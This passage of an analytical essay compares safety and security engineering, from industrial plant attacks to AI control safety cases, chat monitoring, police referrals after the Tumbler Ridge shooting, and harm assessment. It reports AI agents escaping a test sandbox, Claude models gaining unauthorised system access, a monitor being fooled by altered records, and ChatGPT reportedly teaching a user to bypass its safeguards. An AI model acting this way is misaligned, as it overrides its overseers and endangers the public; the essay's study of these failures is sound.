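The second premise failed most clearly. Jeffries and colleagues found that the owner had not properly separated the safety system's network from the rest, and that poor security practices had left the controllers open to reprogramming. A safety calculation that assumed the countermeasures were effective would have been wrong even before the attack began. Suppose such a plant has an emergency every ten years and its safety system fails in one emergency out of 1,000. An accident is then expected once every 10,000 years. With the safety system disabled, one is expected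 every ten years, even if the intruders never cause an emergency themselves.

This plant did not meet the first half of the IEC's principle, since the countermeasures were not in place, and the attack happened two years before the IEC published its report. The attack therefore cannot show what happens at a plant that follows the advice, but it does show that the assumption can become false without the safety engineers knowing. Engineers may find a stuck valve at the next test, whereas these intruders wanted the equipment to appear to be working normally.

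The plant survived partly because the attackers made mistakes and partly because the controllers checked themselves. StJohn-Green and Wetherill attribute the discovery to an integrity check on the system's three redundant channels. That check did not depend on keeping intruders off the network, so it gave the staff a second chance after the network's defences had failed, though they might not have had that chance if the attackers' software had been better written. Jeffries and colleagues also recommend building safety logic from relays, which are harder to attack remotely.

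### Security assumptions in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) outlines a case concluding that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company will not smuggle out sensitive information.

The evidence comes from a test in which a red team builds models that deliberately try to get data out of an imitation of the company's systems. The conclusion then depends on three claims:

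- The red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data.
- The controls, such as monitoring, work at least as well in real use as in the test.
- The developer was cautious in extrapolating from the test to real use.

The second claim is close to the IEC's assumption, except that here the developer has to argue for it. Suppose the controls stop 990 of 1,000 attempts in the test and the developer expects at most three attempts a year. The forecast is then at most 0.03 successful thefts a year, or about one every 33 years. If the agent finds a way to alter the records its monitor reads, and no other control stops it, the forecast rises to as many as three a year. The red team's results would still be valid, but as evidence of how capable the agent is of stealing unguarded data.

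Other AI safety cases could rest on other security assumptions. Imagine a developer that argues its chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon.

| Security assumption | What happens if it fails | What remains of the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secret | A thief runs the model without guardrails or monitoring | Evidence about customers who use the developer's own service |
| The guardrails stay intact | Customers get answers the model should refuse | Monitoring, account bans and any limits on what the model knows |
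| Nobody tampers with the monitors | Misuse goes unnoticed | The guardrails, though the developer may not learn when they fail |

How much of a safety case survives a security failure depends on why the developer considers the model safe. If tests show that the model cannot give useful help with weapons even when its guardrails are off, a jailbreak does little to weaken the case. Theft weakens it more, because the thief could train the model further, but the case does not fail immediately. If the model could help and only its guardrails prevent it, there is no safety case for a stolen copy. Security therefore matters more as models become more capable, because developers can rely less on the models' inability to help.

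OpenAI's tests in July 2026 relied on a similar assumption. Running the agents without the usual filters was reasonable only if the sandbox held, and it did not. The refinery in 2017 at least had controllers that checked themselves after the network's defences failed.

### Protection against named threats

The European standards body ETSI also uses the term "security environment", but defines it as a description of circumstances rather than a set of working measures. ETSI's *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025) requires the analyst to record the intended use, the assets, the threats that call for protection, the "threat agents" (the specific means of carrying out a threat) and any security policies. For the agent in the safety case above, part of the record might look like this.

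| Part of the description | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The agent edits code on the company's network and has no internet access |
| Assets | The monitor, the activity records it reads and the agent's account |
| Threats | Someone or something alters the records or misleads the monitor |
| Threat agents | Commands from the agent's own account; instructions hidden in a file |
| Policies | Only two named engineers may change the monitor |

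The developer could then claim that the monitor resists these two threat agents and support each part of the claim with a test. A reader would see that the claim does not cover, say, a dishonest engineer. Ladkin prefers ETSI's definition because a safety engineer who reads the list cannot conclude that security is assured in general, since the list may omit threats. An analyst can also try to prove that the measures suffice against everything listed, although Ladkin warns that such proofs are hard.

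ETSI's method also requires the analyst to repeat the analysis with the chosen countermeasures in place. An analyst who treats part of the system as someone else's environment to reduce the work must show that this does no harm there and that someone has reasonably analysed the risk. An engineer following that rule could not leave security to a colleague and just assume that it holds.

However, a list can be incomplete. Before July 2026, an analyst at OpenAI might well have listed "the agent connects directly to the internet" and overlooked the service that supplied approved software. ETSI's threat groups also concern attacks on a system, such as interception, manipulation and denial of service. A customer who gets correct chemistry answers by asking ordinary questions does not fit easily into any of them, so the developer would still need a separate analysis of harm.

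Any list may go out of date sooner for AI systems. In a short annex on these systems, ETSI advises analysts to consider how likely the system's behaviour is to change over time and how that would affect the risk. StJohn-Green and Wetherill argue that even in ordinary plants, new knowledge should trigger a fresh security assessment, regardless of the schedule. For an AI developer, a new jailbreak would be an obvious trigger. The BSI panel also wants safety and security engineers to record their assumptions and let the other discipline test them. It treats a safety system that carries on as before after an attack has been detected as a sign that something needs improving.

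Naming the threats means giving up some confidentiality. ETSI warns that a finished analysis can itself be a weakness, because attackers can use it to see where to look, and advises care in publishing it. Attackers do seek such information. After the August attack, the intruders at the Saudi plant broke into a file server to learn how the staff had responded. An AI developer could publish the list of threats its safety case covers and give the details of untested or unrepaired weaknesses only to an outside reviewer. The public would then know which threats the developer claims to have protected against, but would have to trust the reviewer to judge how well the protections work.

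## Conflicts: when a security measure makes a system less safe, and the reverse

A waterworks could protect its chlorine analyser against every listed threat and still become more dangerous if, for example, a new password kept an operator from stopping a pump in time. PERA cites the draft of IEC TS 63069, which defines a conflict as a situation in which a system cannot reach its required performance because its safety measures and security countermeasures "are not coordinated".

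The definition fits most conflicts in plants, but not those that no amount of coordination could remove. Let *S* be the set of designs that meet the safety requirements and *C* the set that meet the security requirements, counting only designs the owners can afford. There is a true conflict if

*S ∩ C = ∅*,

meaning that no design meets both. If such a design exists and the plant has built a different one, the problem is poor coordination.

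Whether two requirements conflict often depends on money. In an example from Ladkin, keeping an airport's vending machines available at all times requires the terminal to stay open day and night, while security requires it to open only when a guard is on duty. These requirements conflict only if the airport can't afford night guards.

Engineers have few good tools for finding conflicts. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 formal methods for analysing safety and security together. None had a new way to represent how safety and security interact or to measure a trade-off between them. The provisional specification that the IEC published in 2020 and later withdrew did have a clause on conflict resolution.

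### A password, a fire door and a patch

Office systems often lock an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords. SEQRED's *There Is No Minimum OT Security Checklist*, a security vendor's blog post, warns that the same rule could be catastrophic if it locks out an operator during a process alarm. At the waterworks, an operator who mistyped the password five times while the chlorine was rising would be unable to intervene for 15 minutes. Password-protected screen savers can cause similar delays. Secura's *Implementation conflicts in IT and OT environments*, a consultancy's paper, recommends putting safety first, which means operators' screens may stay unlocked even though office screens lock.

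A trade-off analysis covers each measure's purpose and its drawbacks in an emergency. The lockout is meant to stop someone from trying thousands of passwords, which an attacker would normally do over the network. The waterworks can therefore keep it for remote logins and drop it in the control room. SEQRED recommends a similar division, with simple logins for operators and stronger checks where the office network meets the plant. Both requirements can then be met, so the conflict came from poor coordination.

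The plant loses some security, because anyone who walks into the control room can now use the controls. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, suggest that engineers settle such conflicts in favour of either safety or security, then add another layer of protection to make up for what the other loses. Here that layer could be a lock on the control-room door.

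That lock creates its own conflict, since people must be able to get out in a fire. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) writes the problem as two rules: the door is unlocked if there is a fire, and it is locked if nobody has shown a valid pass.

| Fire? | Valid pass? | Fire rule requires | Pass rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | Locked |
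| No | Yes | – | – |
| Yes | Yes | Unlocked | – |
| Yes | No | Unlocked | Locked |

The contradiction in the last row is easy to spot, but a large project has too many requirements to compare by hand. Nigam and colleagues pick out requirements that mention the same signal, here the door lock, then use a logic program to check whether those requirements can contradict each other. They resolve this contradiction by applying the pass rule only when there is no fire.

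Safety then takes priority, and intruders can exploit this. Kolb and colleagues give the example of setting off a fire alarm to release a lock. *Integrating Fire Safety and Security Objectives with Stewe Gwynne and Aoife Hunt* (2024), an episode of the Fire Science Show podcast, raises the possibility of an attacker using a fire as a decoy.

A better solution is to set separate rules for leaving and entering. *Design of an Automated Intrusion Detection System incorporating an Alarm* (2009) describes exit bars that open when pushed, and electric locks that stay locked without power but still let people leave by turning the handle. A building can therefore let anyone leave while admitting only people with a pass, although firefighters will need a key. In a prison, the security rule restricts leaving, so it does conflict with safety, and in an emergency guards have to let people out and watch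 them outside.

Patches are a harder case because security and safety conflict over timing. Menon and Vidalis explain that security depends on continual updates, but safety engineers have to revalidate a critical system after each change. In *How Likely Is That To Kill Anyone?*, Ginter suggests answering an order to patch everything at once with the question in the title. A typical refinery shuts down completely only once every three years, so a patch that engineers can test only during a complete shutdown waits 18 months on average.

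Suppose a flaw in the waterworks' analyser would let an attacker disable it. Let *a* be the chance per month that someone does so, *t* the number of months until engineers can test the patch, and *b* the chance that the untested patch disables the analyser by itself. If both failures would be equally bad, the plant should patch at once when, roughly,

*a × t > b*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *a* is 0.1% a month, the wait is 18 months and patching carries a 1% risk. Waiting then carries a 1.8% risk, so the plant should patch. But the engineers could also unplug the analyser from the network and leave its direct wire to the outlet valve in place. If that cuts *a* to 0.01% a month, the risk of waiting falls to 0.18%, and the plant should wait. Someone would then have to walk over and read the display.

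Even scanning for security flaws can be dangerous. NIST warns that active scans, which send messages to the equipment, can make devices unstable and affect safety. It advises plants to run them during planned outages. Passive scans only monitor existing traffic, but they often take days and miss any device that sends no traffic.

### When nobody foresaw the conflict

No analysis will find every conflict in advance, so Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* (2024), a column by the engineer Ian Verhappen, argues that every organisation needs a default rule for conflicts that arise in the middle of the night, when operators can't call anyone. The rule could put safety first and rely on network zones to contain an intruder. It could put security first and rely on the safety system, which would probably interrupt production. Or it could have the operators run the plant manually. Verhappen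 would put safety first, but only if the network is well designed.

A default matters because security teams and safety engineers have different priorities once an incident has begun. Menon and Vidalis note that a security team may shut down or quarantine a compromised machine that the wider system needs to reach a safe state. The team may also let an attack continue to collect evidence, while safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue.

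*Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) finds that direct conflicts between safety and security appear almost exclusively after something has gone wrong. In its example, a security response during a Facebook outage kept engineers from connecting remotely to repair the fault, so someone had to go to the machines in person. The paper concludes that such a system can be safe or secure but not both. That seems too strong for this case, since a separate emergency connection might have allowed remote repair without weakening security.

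### Sharing accidents and hiding weaknesses

Safety and security professionals also disagree about who should hear of a failure. Safety culture encourages people to tell colleagues, competitors and the public about accidents and near misses. Security teams share information too, but Menon and Vidalis point out that news of an ongoing incident can reveal a weakness and put other systems at risk.

Research in aviation suggests that safety and security are divided in practice as well as in publications. Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe airports where security screeners and safety staff have different training, different technology and completely different ways of working, and where separate regulations and contracts keep them apart. A few field studies confirm tensions between the two disciplines in daily work. The European and French aviation authorities have nevertheless made their safety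 regulators responsible for security too, with little research on how to combine the two.

The Aurora weakness in power stations shows how secrecy can fail. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers used it to wreck a 27-tonne generator in less than four minutes. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, explains that the attack exploited a gap in the grid's protection equipment. Researchers at the laboratory had described weaknesses of this kind in 2004, but the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid did not alert the industry until at least six years after the discovery. By 2013 only two suppliers sold a device to prevent the attack.

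In 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security mistakenly released a video of the Aurora test and 840 pages of documents in response to a man's request for records about a different Aurora, an attack on Google. Anyone could then read about the weakness. Secrecy wasn't the only reason for the slow repairs, since changes to safety equipment often need new certification and officials were hard to persuade. But plant owners who had not heard of the weakness could hardly fix it.

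### Private conversations against monitoring for misuse

An AI provider that deletes every conversation immediately cannot leak it later, but it also cannot check past conversations to find out who has been misusing its model. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, though few of those users had anything to do with the case. The duty to keep new chats lasted until September. A provider that stores conversations to look for misuse also risks having them used for unrelated purposes, such as evidence in a lawsuit, because it does not fully control who will later demand them.

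Leaving conversations unmonitored can do much more harm than monitoring them. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada. Employees then read the conversations and closed the account. If OpenAI had not scanned conversations, its employees would have had no flagged account to review.

Part of this conflict comes from poor coordination. A program can check messages as they arrive, keep the suspicious ones for trained staff and delete the rest after a few weeks. No human then reads most users' messages, and an attacker who breaks in finds much less data. However, the provider cannot detect patterns that become suspicious only months later.

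Analysing conversations in bulk can recover some of those patterns. Anthropic described a tool that does this, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then the tool groups similar summaries and staff see descriptions of the groups. Clio drops groups that are too small, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, whose individual conversations looked harmless.

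The results are encouraging, though Anthropic was testing its own tool. The rule about small groups also limits what such a tool can do for safety. If it hides groups of fewer than 100 people, it will reveal a fraud run through 500 accounts but not one man planning to poison a reservoir. The provider has to examine individual conversations to find him, so privacy and monitoring do conflict in the case of rare and very dangerous users. The provider can only limit how many conversations its staff read and how long it keeps them.

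### A user's confidentiality against a warning to the police

The owner of the Canadian account had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the posts, and the company closed the account but did not tell the police. About eight months later, on February 10, 2026, the user attacked a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that another 27 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the authorities only after the shooting.

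In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI explains that its reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Closing the account stopped ChatGPT from helping the user through that account, but the company could no longer see what the user was thinking, and nobody who could visit the user knew there was a reason to.

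No confidential information leaked in June 2025, so by a confidentiality-centred standard OpenAI handled the case well. There are good reasons for that standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the worry that companies and governments will watch private conversations in the name of public safety. A mistaken report can also bring armed police to the home of a novelist, or a frightened teenager who has told a chatbot about violent thoughts but does not intend to act on them.

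Invented figures show how the threshold works. Suppose that a service has 100 million users and that 100 of them are planning an attack.

| Threshold for telling the police | Real planners referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Flexible | 60 | 5,940 | 1% |

The flexible threshold catches 40 more planners and sends the police to 5,860 more people who were not planning anything, or about 147 for each extra planner. It is worth adopting if one correct referral prevents more harm, on average, than 147 mistaken ones cause. The flexible threshold is probably better if the police usually make a polite visit, but it may not be if they often act violently or cannot act on a vague report.

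OpenAI has made its criteria for referring users to police more flexible. Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did so on advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. OpenAI vice-president Ann O'Leary wrote after the shooting that the change had happened "several months ago". If it came before February, reviewing accounts closed under the old criteria might have identified the shooter's.

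The new criteria would have caught this attacker, but this is weak evidence that they work, because almost any lower threshold would catch a case that is already known. To judge the criteria, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI refers, how many of them are dangerous, and what happens to the others.

British Columbia doubts that OpenAI has done enough. The province began preparing a lawsuit in the summer, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canadian province prepares lawsuit against OpenAI after school mass shooting* (2026), and sued in California in September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the allegations that OpenAI failed to warn the police and never delivered the safety reforms it had promised.

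The case is in California, where the state's supreme court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The ruling is a compromise between confidentiality and safety, since the therapist keeps everything secret except a serious danger to others. It fits a chatbot provider less well, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had a written record of someone they had never met.

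It is also unclear whether a duty to warn saves lives. In a 2014 study comparing US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duties to warn had raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. One study of therapists cannot settle the question for chatbots, but it suggests that users' trust can matter for safety as well as privacy. A provider could protect some of that trust by publishing its threshold for contacting the police, having a clinician review each case, and giving the police only the messages that show the danger.

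### Secret weaknesses against public reports

In September 2026 an American journalist at *Mother Jones* published some of the attacker's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that, according to these conversations, ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards. The journalist was still trying to get answers from OpenAI.

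A security team would have good reason to keep such exchanges private, because the next attacker could copy the method. But if nobody had published them, the public and the Canadian government would have known only that OpenAI had closed an account and not called the police, and not that the guardrails might have failed. Other developers would have had no reason to check whether their models give the same advice.

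Writing two versions of a report removes much of this conflict. The public version states that a model explained how to bypass its safeguards, when this happened, what harm followed and whether the developer has fixed it. The exact messages go to the developer, to rival developers whose models may share the weakness, and to a regulator or outside researcher who can test the repair. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, reproduces OpenAI's letter to the minister. The part of a report that describes how a company reached a decision doesn't need a secret version, because it gives attackers very little help.

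Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally does not punish an accidental violation if the person reports it promptly. People have kept using the system for half a century, which is good evidence that they trust it, although nobody can say exactly how many crashes it has prevented. The reports mostly concern mistakes, so publishing them rarely risks helping an attacker.

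California adopted a similar compromise for AI in September 2025, with a law that requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The office can keep the reports from the public and is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, so there is no public record yet of how well this works. The law is also aimed at very large disasters, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, so the shooting in Tumbler Ridge would probably not have counted.

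The better evidence so far comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published its attack, and Hugging Face's early notice of the July 2026 break-in let its users check their own accounts. In both cases, the people who could reduce the harm were outside the company that had the information. Companies probably choose to disclose the cases that reflect well on them, so readers can infer little from these successes about the weaknesses companies keep secret.

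## Should harm assessment contain the threat model?

A developer that publishes one weakness and keeps another secret has to compare the harm each choice might cause. Its security team can explain how an attacker would use the weakness, and its safety team can explain who would get hurt, but somebody has to bring the two accounts together. Khlaaf proposes a single assessment that starts from harm and contains the threat model. The argument runs roughly as follows:

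1. The main concern about an AI system is the damage it may do to its surroundings.
2. Threat modelling exists to protect a system from its surroundings, so it is a poor way to find that damage.
3. A threat can count as one kind of hazard, so a search for hazards can include threats.
4. The threat model therefore belongs inside a safety assessment.

Khlaaf concludes that safety frameworks "can often subsume threat models" if harm is the main concern. Security specialists would still do the threat modelling and pass their findings to the safety assessment, a practice known as security-informed safety.

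At the waterworks, the assessment would begin with "too much chlorine reaches the town" and list possible causes, such as a misread unit, a stuck sensor or a hijacked assistant. Under the hijacked assistant, a security engineer would add the routes an attacker could take. The vendor's copies of the network diagrams would appear there too, because an intruder could use them to plan an attack.

### The operational design domain

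Khlaaf limits the assessment to the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow, so its makers have to state where it is meant to drive. For other AI systems, Khlaaf uses five categories instead of roads and weather.

| Category | What it records | Possible entries for the waterworks assistant |
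|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Dosing and maintenance at one waterworks |
| Users and agents | People who use, build, own or supply data for the system, or whom it makes judgements about | Operators, the manager, the vendor's engineers |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | The chlorine sensor, suppliers' emails, the dosing command |
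| Protected characteristics | Groups that might suffer more than others | Age and health, since germs are more dangerous to babies and the sick |
| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Pumps, network diagrams, alarm logic |

The assessor goes through the combinations and records each hazard, its possible triggers and its consequences, then rates its severity from 1 to 4 and its frequency from A to E. In Khlaaf's example, a skin-cancer classifier that works badly on darker skin is rated 2B (critical and probable). The assessor then chooses protections, turns them into safety requirements and rates the hazard again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remains.

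This can be a lot of work. Khlaaf's sample lists contain eight main kinds of user or agent, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which makes 1,064 combinations for one application before the assessor has considered any vectors. Most of these will be empty, and a waterworks could check them all. A vendor that sold the same model in all 17 of Khlaaf's sample fields would have more than 18,000 to check.

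The townspeople also don't fit any of the suggested roles well, because they don't use the assistant or appear in its data. Khlaaf invites assessors to add categories, and a waterworks should add one for the people who drink its water.

A written limit on a system's domain also has to be enforced. The waterworks can describe its assistant as a tool for dosing and maintenance, but an operator could still ask it about explosives. Only a guardrail or a restricted set of commands would keep the assistant within its domain, and people may try to bypass either one. The safety assessment therefore depends on some security work from the start.

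### Do the premises hold?

The first premise holds for the waterworks but not for every customer. A law firm that uses the same model to search its files probably worries most about one client's secrets reaching another. This doesn't refute Khlaaf's conclusion, which applies only when harm is the main concern.

The second premise is true of traditional security methods. Khlaaf criticises proposals to pay members of the public for finding harmful AI behaviour and to rank their findings with DREAD, a scoring method for security threats. Such scores grade individual vulnerabilities and can miss a harmful design. Khlaaf also calls them subjective, but this is a weaker complaint, because choosing between ratings such as 2B and 3C also takes judgement.

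However, AI companies now use "threat model" in another sense. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". One example is a customer who uses a model to make a biological weapon. A team that uses such threat models is already assessing harm, so the second premise gives it no reason to change its method.

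The third premise causes the most trouble. Let *T* be the set of events that begin with a threat and *H* the set of events that end in harm. The whole threat model fits inside a harm assessment only if

*T ⊆ H*,

meaning that every threat leads to harm. If harm means injury or damage to property or the environment, this is false, since a curious employee who reads a salary list has breached confidentiality and injured nobody. Khlaaf avoids part of the problem by counting lost assets as harm and asking organisations to consider the confidentiality and privacy of their assets. But if every breach counts as harm, the premise becomes true by definition, and the instruction to start from harm no longer tells an assessor what to examine first.

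The harm assessment should contain part of the threat model, namely the threats that could lead to injury or damage (the overlap of *T* and *H*), because the people who write the assessment know how bad the consequences would be.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in the AI Now Institute paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that broad tests of capability uplift, or what a model could help people do, are not hazard analyses in the traditional sense because they aren't tied to a particular use. This is a fair objection to a test that only measures whether a model knows a lot of chemistry. But a novice using a chatbot to poison a reservoir is a much more specific case, with a known victim, substance and route, and it seems suitable for a harm assessment.

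### Objections and replies

People disagree about what counts as harm. Khlaaf's second-highest severity grade includes manipulation and radicalisation, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a chatbot that argues well for a political party has manipulated anyone. They can still agree that deaths, injuries and wrecked equipment are harms, and start with those. People also disagree about what counts as confidential, such as whether a pattern in a plant's pressure readings is a trade secret. An operational design domain narrows the dispute about harm for a particular use. Companies assessing a general-purpose model tend to narrow it by considering only catastrophes.

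Likelihoods are also mostly unknown. Khlaaf leaves the problem open and writes that better methods will have to come from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. A threat model doesn't solve it either, since nobody knows how often attackers will try. Assessors can grade likelihood in words, as Anthropic does in its reports on its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

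Verbal grades let readers follow the reasoning, but they can hide large disagreements. Suppose an assessor judges that misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate it, where "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 0.05 × 0.4, or one in 50. If it means one in a million, the chance is one in 2.5 million. A reader might want to stop development in the first case and continue in the second. An assessor who can't defend a single number should at least give a range.

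Security specialists may worry that a safety team will give too little thought to attackers. For example, an assessor might rate it "improbable" that two chlorine sensors would give the same false reading, forgetting that an intruder could cause it. To prevent this, the security team can rate any event an attacker could trigger, based on how easy the attack is. Khlaaf expects assessments to involve specialists in security, law and policy as well as safety. The arrangement will still fail if the safety manager can overrule the security team's ratings to save money.

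Judging harm also gives developers power over lawful speech. A confidentiality rule mostly limits who may read particular information, while a developer that judges harm has to decide whether a nurse may ask about lethal doses or a novelist about a school shooting. Its decisions affect everyone who uses the model. Refusing to judge is also a decision, because the model would then answer someone planning a poisoning. The developer can limit its power by refusing only requests that could lead to serious harm, publishing its rules and letting people outside the company decide how much risk is tolerable.

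Khlaaf and Myers West base a similar division of labour on the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society decides whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the risks of ordinary life. That would allow two deaths a year in a town of 20,000. There is good reason to ask the town's residents, since they would probably not accept that risk from an AI assistant at their waterworks.

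Anthropic's arrangements give outsiders less power than Starr wanted. The chief executive and another company official decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, publish their comments but cannot block a release. The policy guarantees such a review only if a report both covers models that can largely automate AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

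The last objection is that a breach of confidence can be wrong even when nobody is hurt. Suppose a waterworks employee uses the assistant to read a colleague's medical letter, tells no one and soon forgets it. The colleague never finds out and loses nothing, but most people would still say the employee had wronged them. An assessor could call the loss of privacy a harm, but it would get the lowest severity grade, and there might never be any safeguards against it.

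A better reply is to treat confidentiality as a rule that the assistant must follow regardless of the harm score, much as doctors keep patients' records confidential in all but exceptional cases. This concedes much of the objection. The harm assessment can then contain the part of the threat model that concerns injury and damage, while the duty to keep confidences remains separate.

### Three rival arrangements

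Qi and colleagues would keep safety and security as two explicit aims, whatever anyone calls them. In their hypothetical example, academics campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming the rules will include security, but officials who use the word more narrowly write rules that leave security out. Khlaaf's proposal could go wrong in the same way if a manager saw the title "safety assessment" and decided that the security team didn't need to attend.

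Recent incidents support having both. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests, after someone misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and the one in the British institute's tests that summer, to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Fixing only the test environment would have left the models just as willing to take harmful actions elsewhere.

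Someone still has to choose when two equal aims conflict, as when a password lockout keeps a plant operator from the controls. Plants usually settle such conflicts by asking which choice endangers people more. That is a harm assessment, so Qi and colleagues' arrangement may resemble Khlaaf's in practice.

Lin, Sun and Shroff prefer to keep the fields separate, because accidents and attacks call for different tools. Funders could then direct money to a particular kind of risk, and regulators could require pre-release tests for safety and incident-response plans for security. But they also call for "unified" risk management, with mixed teams and monitoring for both accidents and attacks. They describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a safety flaw and the repair creates a new weakness. Two departments that rarely talked would handle this badly. Their disagreement with Khlaaf is therefore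 more about research and regulation than about how a company should assess its own system.

In the forum post *For Policy's Sake*, a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company makes the regulatory case for distinguishing security from safety. The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The lawyer reads its article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as mainly about security, and its articles on transparency and human oversight as mainly about safety. If regulators merge the two, they may treat a well-defended system as a safe one. The lawyer accepts, however, that a rigid division could reinforce the barriers between teams.

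The third possibility is to make safety a branch of security, a view that Qi and colleagues attribute to a 2023 article by Joseph Thacker. One argument for it is that an attacker can use almost any flaw. Lin, Sun and Shroff note that someone spreading disinformation could exploit a model's predictable biases. Another is that many companies already have a security department with a budget and staff on call at night. But some harms involve no attacker, such as when a storm washes germs into the river that supplies a waterworks. A security team that also handled storms, misread units and stuck sensors would need to learn most of what a safety engineer knows.

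For a system with a defined use, Khlaaf's arrangement seems the best of the four, provided that security specialists grade the attacks and confidentiality still has its own rules. The case for it is weaker for a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot complete the assessment.

### Whose security?

"Security" can also mean national security, which changes who is protected. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and officials present AI as an arms race with China and use this to justify deploying systems with less testing than other military or safety-critical equipment would need. The developers end up deciding how much risk other people must bear.

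Starr distinguished between measuring harm on an individual scale and on a societal scale. If 365 people are each disabled for one day, the total is the same as if one person is disabled for a year. The second case is worse on the individual scale, because one person bears all the harm, but the two are equal on the societal scale, where only the total matters. Starr observed that democracies use a mixture of the two scales, while autocracies and military organisations lean towards the societal one. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that an arms race will push democracies towards the societal scale too.

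One example comes from the war in Gaza, where the Israeli military used data from mobile-phone towers to estimate how many civilians were in an area. The method missed people whose phones were off and children who had no phone. Such an error makes an attack look less harmful than it is, and the people left out have no way to correct the figure.

A milder version of the problem can arise at AI companies. If "AI security" comes to mean keeping foreign spies away from model weights, it protects the laboratory. Guarding the weights also protects the public when a thief could use the model to build weapons, but it doesn't protect a town whose waterworks uses an AI assistant that follows instructions in a doctored email.

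Competition has already affected at least one company's commitments. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but any developer can make the same argument, and the public then has no firm limit to rely on.

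A good reply to the wider critique is that national-security agencies pay attention to biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which would kill members of the public as well as weaken the state. These agencies also have money, secret intelligence and experience of determined opponents. An office concerned only with data protection would have no reason to ask whether a chatbot could help someone poison a reservoir.

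Khlaaf and Myers West also understate what AI can do. They write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's discovery of a new attack on HAWK. But their point about testing doesn't depend on this claim, and probably becomes more important as systems become more capable.

Britain has tried to focus on severe misuse. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, US vice-president JD Vance had said in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of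 speech.

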